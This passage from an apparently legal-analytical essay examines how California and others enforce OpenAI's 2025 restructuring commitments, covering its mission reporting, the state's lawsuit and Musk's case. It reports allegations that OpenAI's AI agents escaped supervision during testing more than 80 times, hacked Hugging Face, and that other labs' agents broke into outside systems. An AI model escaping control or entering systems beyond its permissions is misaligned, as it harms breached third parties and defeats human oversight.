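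*OpenAI Report Card*, from October 2026, grades OpenAI by subject. It says OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent," and accuses it of removing safety from its mission and dismantling its safety teams. The bad grades were predictable, because the reviewers write that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit.

The review is useful on directors' business ties, where it draws on court documents. It is less reliable on the legal texts. Its complaints about the mission's wording and the safety committee's staffing both rest on misreadings of those texts, so an attorney general could not bring either complaint to court as written.

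### The first mission report

Paragraph 17 should have made reviews like these easier to write by requiring the PBC to publish "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission." This goes further than Delaware's statute, which requires a public benefit corporation to send its stockholders a statement every two years but does not by default require publication.

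OpenAI had not published such a report by early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. The PBC came into existence on 28 October 2025, so on the most natural reading the first report was due by 28 October 2026. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI has published it since.

California could easily prove that OpenAI missed a deadline. OpenAI might argue that "annually" means once per financial year, or that the first report covers 2026 and will follow in early 2027, but a court could settle that quickly. California would find it harder to challenge a poor report, because the paragraph does not specify what the report must contain. OpenAI could describe its products, its users and the Foundation's grants and say that this demonstrates progress.

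Before OpenAI wrote the report, Not For Private Gain asked that it include, among other things, figures on the staff, money and technology that the safety committee receives, so that readers could compare them from year to year. It asked how the committee had learned of safety incidents and responded to them. It also requested examples of directors facing a conflict between their duties to the Foundation and to the PBC, and asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. The last question matters because if the same lawyers advise both boards, the Foundation may never hear the case for using its powers against the company.

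OpenAI does not have to answer any of these questions in the report. The attorneys general could ask them in their meetings, but the answers might stay private.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

Bonta's office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in late summer 2026. It served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued in San Francisco on 16 November.

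The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, along with up to 100 unnamed others. It is based on California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets the state stop conduct, such as pollution, that endangers the community at large.

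In its deception claim, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant supervision, while it deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The nuisance claim is about the danger. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's announcement of the case, argued that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

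California also alleges that the attack was one of many failures. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. In response to subpoenas, it allegedly sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

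Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers dangerous. The state is also seeking civil penalties.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. The first point has some merit, since agents from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organizations' systems. But it doesn't rebut the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI itself promised. Pusateri's claim of constructive engagement is also hard to reconcile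 with the state's account of the subpoenas, and the court may have to decide which is right.

Neither claim depends on the memorandum, and the complaint's introduction does not mention it. The route Bonta chose has three advantages. Unfair competition and nuisance law apply directly to the PBC, while the memorandum does not. California can win penalties, which the memorandum does not provide for. The state also does not have to show what any director was thinking, as it would have to do to prove a breach of the mission-only rule.

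California kept the right to bring this case when it signed the memorandum. Under paragraph 23, the memorandum has no effect on other litigation, and in paragraph 28 the attorney general "reserves all rights and waives none."

The lawsuit could still help to enforce the memorandum. When the California Department of Justice announced the deal in October 2025, Bonta said that the concessions ensured "safety will be prioritized." His office now accuses OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If documents from the case showed that directors shared those priorities, they would be the kind of evidence needed for a claim under the mission-only rule. The lawsuit is already before the court that the memorandum names for disputes.

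The alleged stonewalling is also relevant to paragraph 18, which deals with information for the regular meetings. An incomplete answer to a subpoena isn't automatically a breach of that paragraph. But if OpenAI executives met Bonta's staff each quarter and did not mention dozens of escapes, it would be hard to say they provided timely information about operations. Not For Private Gain had presumed that OpenAI was complying with paragraph 18 two months before the state made its allegations.

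Any penalty the Foundation paid in a lawsuit would come out of the charitable assets that the attorney general is supposed to protect. A judgment against the PBC would also reduce the value of the Foundation's stake. Bonta may have included the Foundation because it controls the PBC and a court could order it to use that control. If so, an order about how it supervises the company would do more for the mission than a fine.

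### Musk's lawsuit, other regulators and investors

The best-known attempt by a private person to enforce OpenAI's mission is *Musk v. Altman*, which was at trial in a federal court in California in May 2026. Whatever the result, the case could not give a private person the right to enforce the memorandum, because paragraph 23 confines the terms to the parties. Paragraph 23 also means that OpenAI could not use California's decision not to object as proof that it had treated Musk properly.

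The trial has been useful to the attorneys general. It produced Kolter's testimony about the safety committee, and according to *OpenAI Report Card*, documents exchanged before the trial revealed several deals between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders own shares. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's compliance therefore comes from a competitor's lawsuit, and very little from the reporting that OpenAI promised.

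Officials who have no agreement with OpenAI have also become involved. Boone reported that at least eight states were suing OpenAI by mid-November over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October about safety incidents, privacy and safeguards. Ten state attorneys general also asked the stock market regulator to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. These officials can ask whether a product hurt people or a statement was false, which are much easier questions for a court, instead of having to decide what it means for AGI to benefit humanity.

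Lévesque (2026), a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, doubts that corporate structure makes much difference. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque compared Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's parent is an ordinary corporation, OpenAI has changed its structure twice, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque concluded that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favor of their financial interests.

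OpenAI paused training in August 2026, and its safety committee has delayed models, so Lévesque's "any" is too strong for OpenAI. If these decisions are explained as protecting OpenAI's reputation, and therefore its revenue, then no decision could count against the theory. A weaker version of Lévesque's claim is more convincing, that a structure does not enforce itself and comes under more pressure as a company raises more money.

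A stock market listing would add to that pressure, but it would also bring in new enforcers. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), a summary published two weeks before the report, pointed to shareholder activism and to securities law, which holds listed companies to stricter account. Activists would have less power at OpenAI than usual because the Foundation appoints the directors, but they could still publish criticism, propose resolutions where the rules allow it, and try to gather the two-thirds vote needed to remove a director.

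Securities law is more promising. If the PBC falsely told investors that its safety committee approved every major release, those who lost money as a result could sue for damages, and the regulator could also act. The investors would not have to meet the threshold in section 367, because their claim would concern a false statement rather than balancing. But these rules protect investors from being misled and do not oblige a company to pursue its mission. OpenAI could comply by accurately warning investors that its directors may put profit first on matters other than safety and security.
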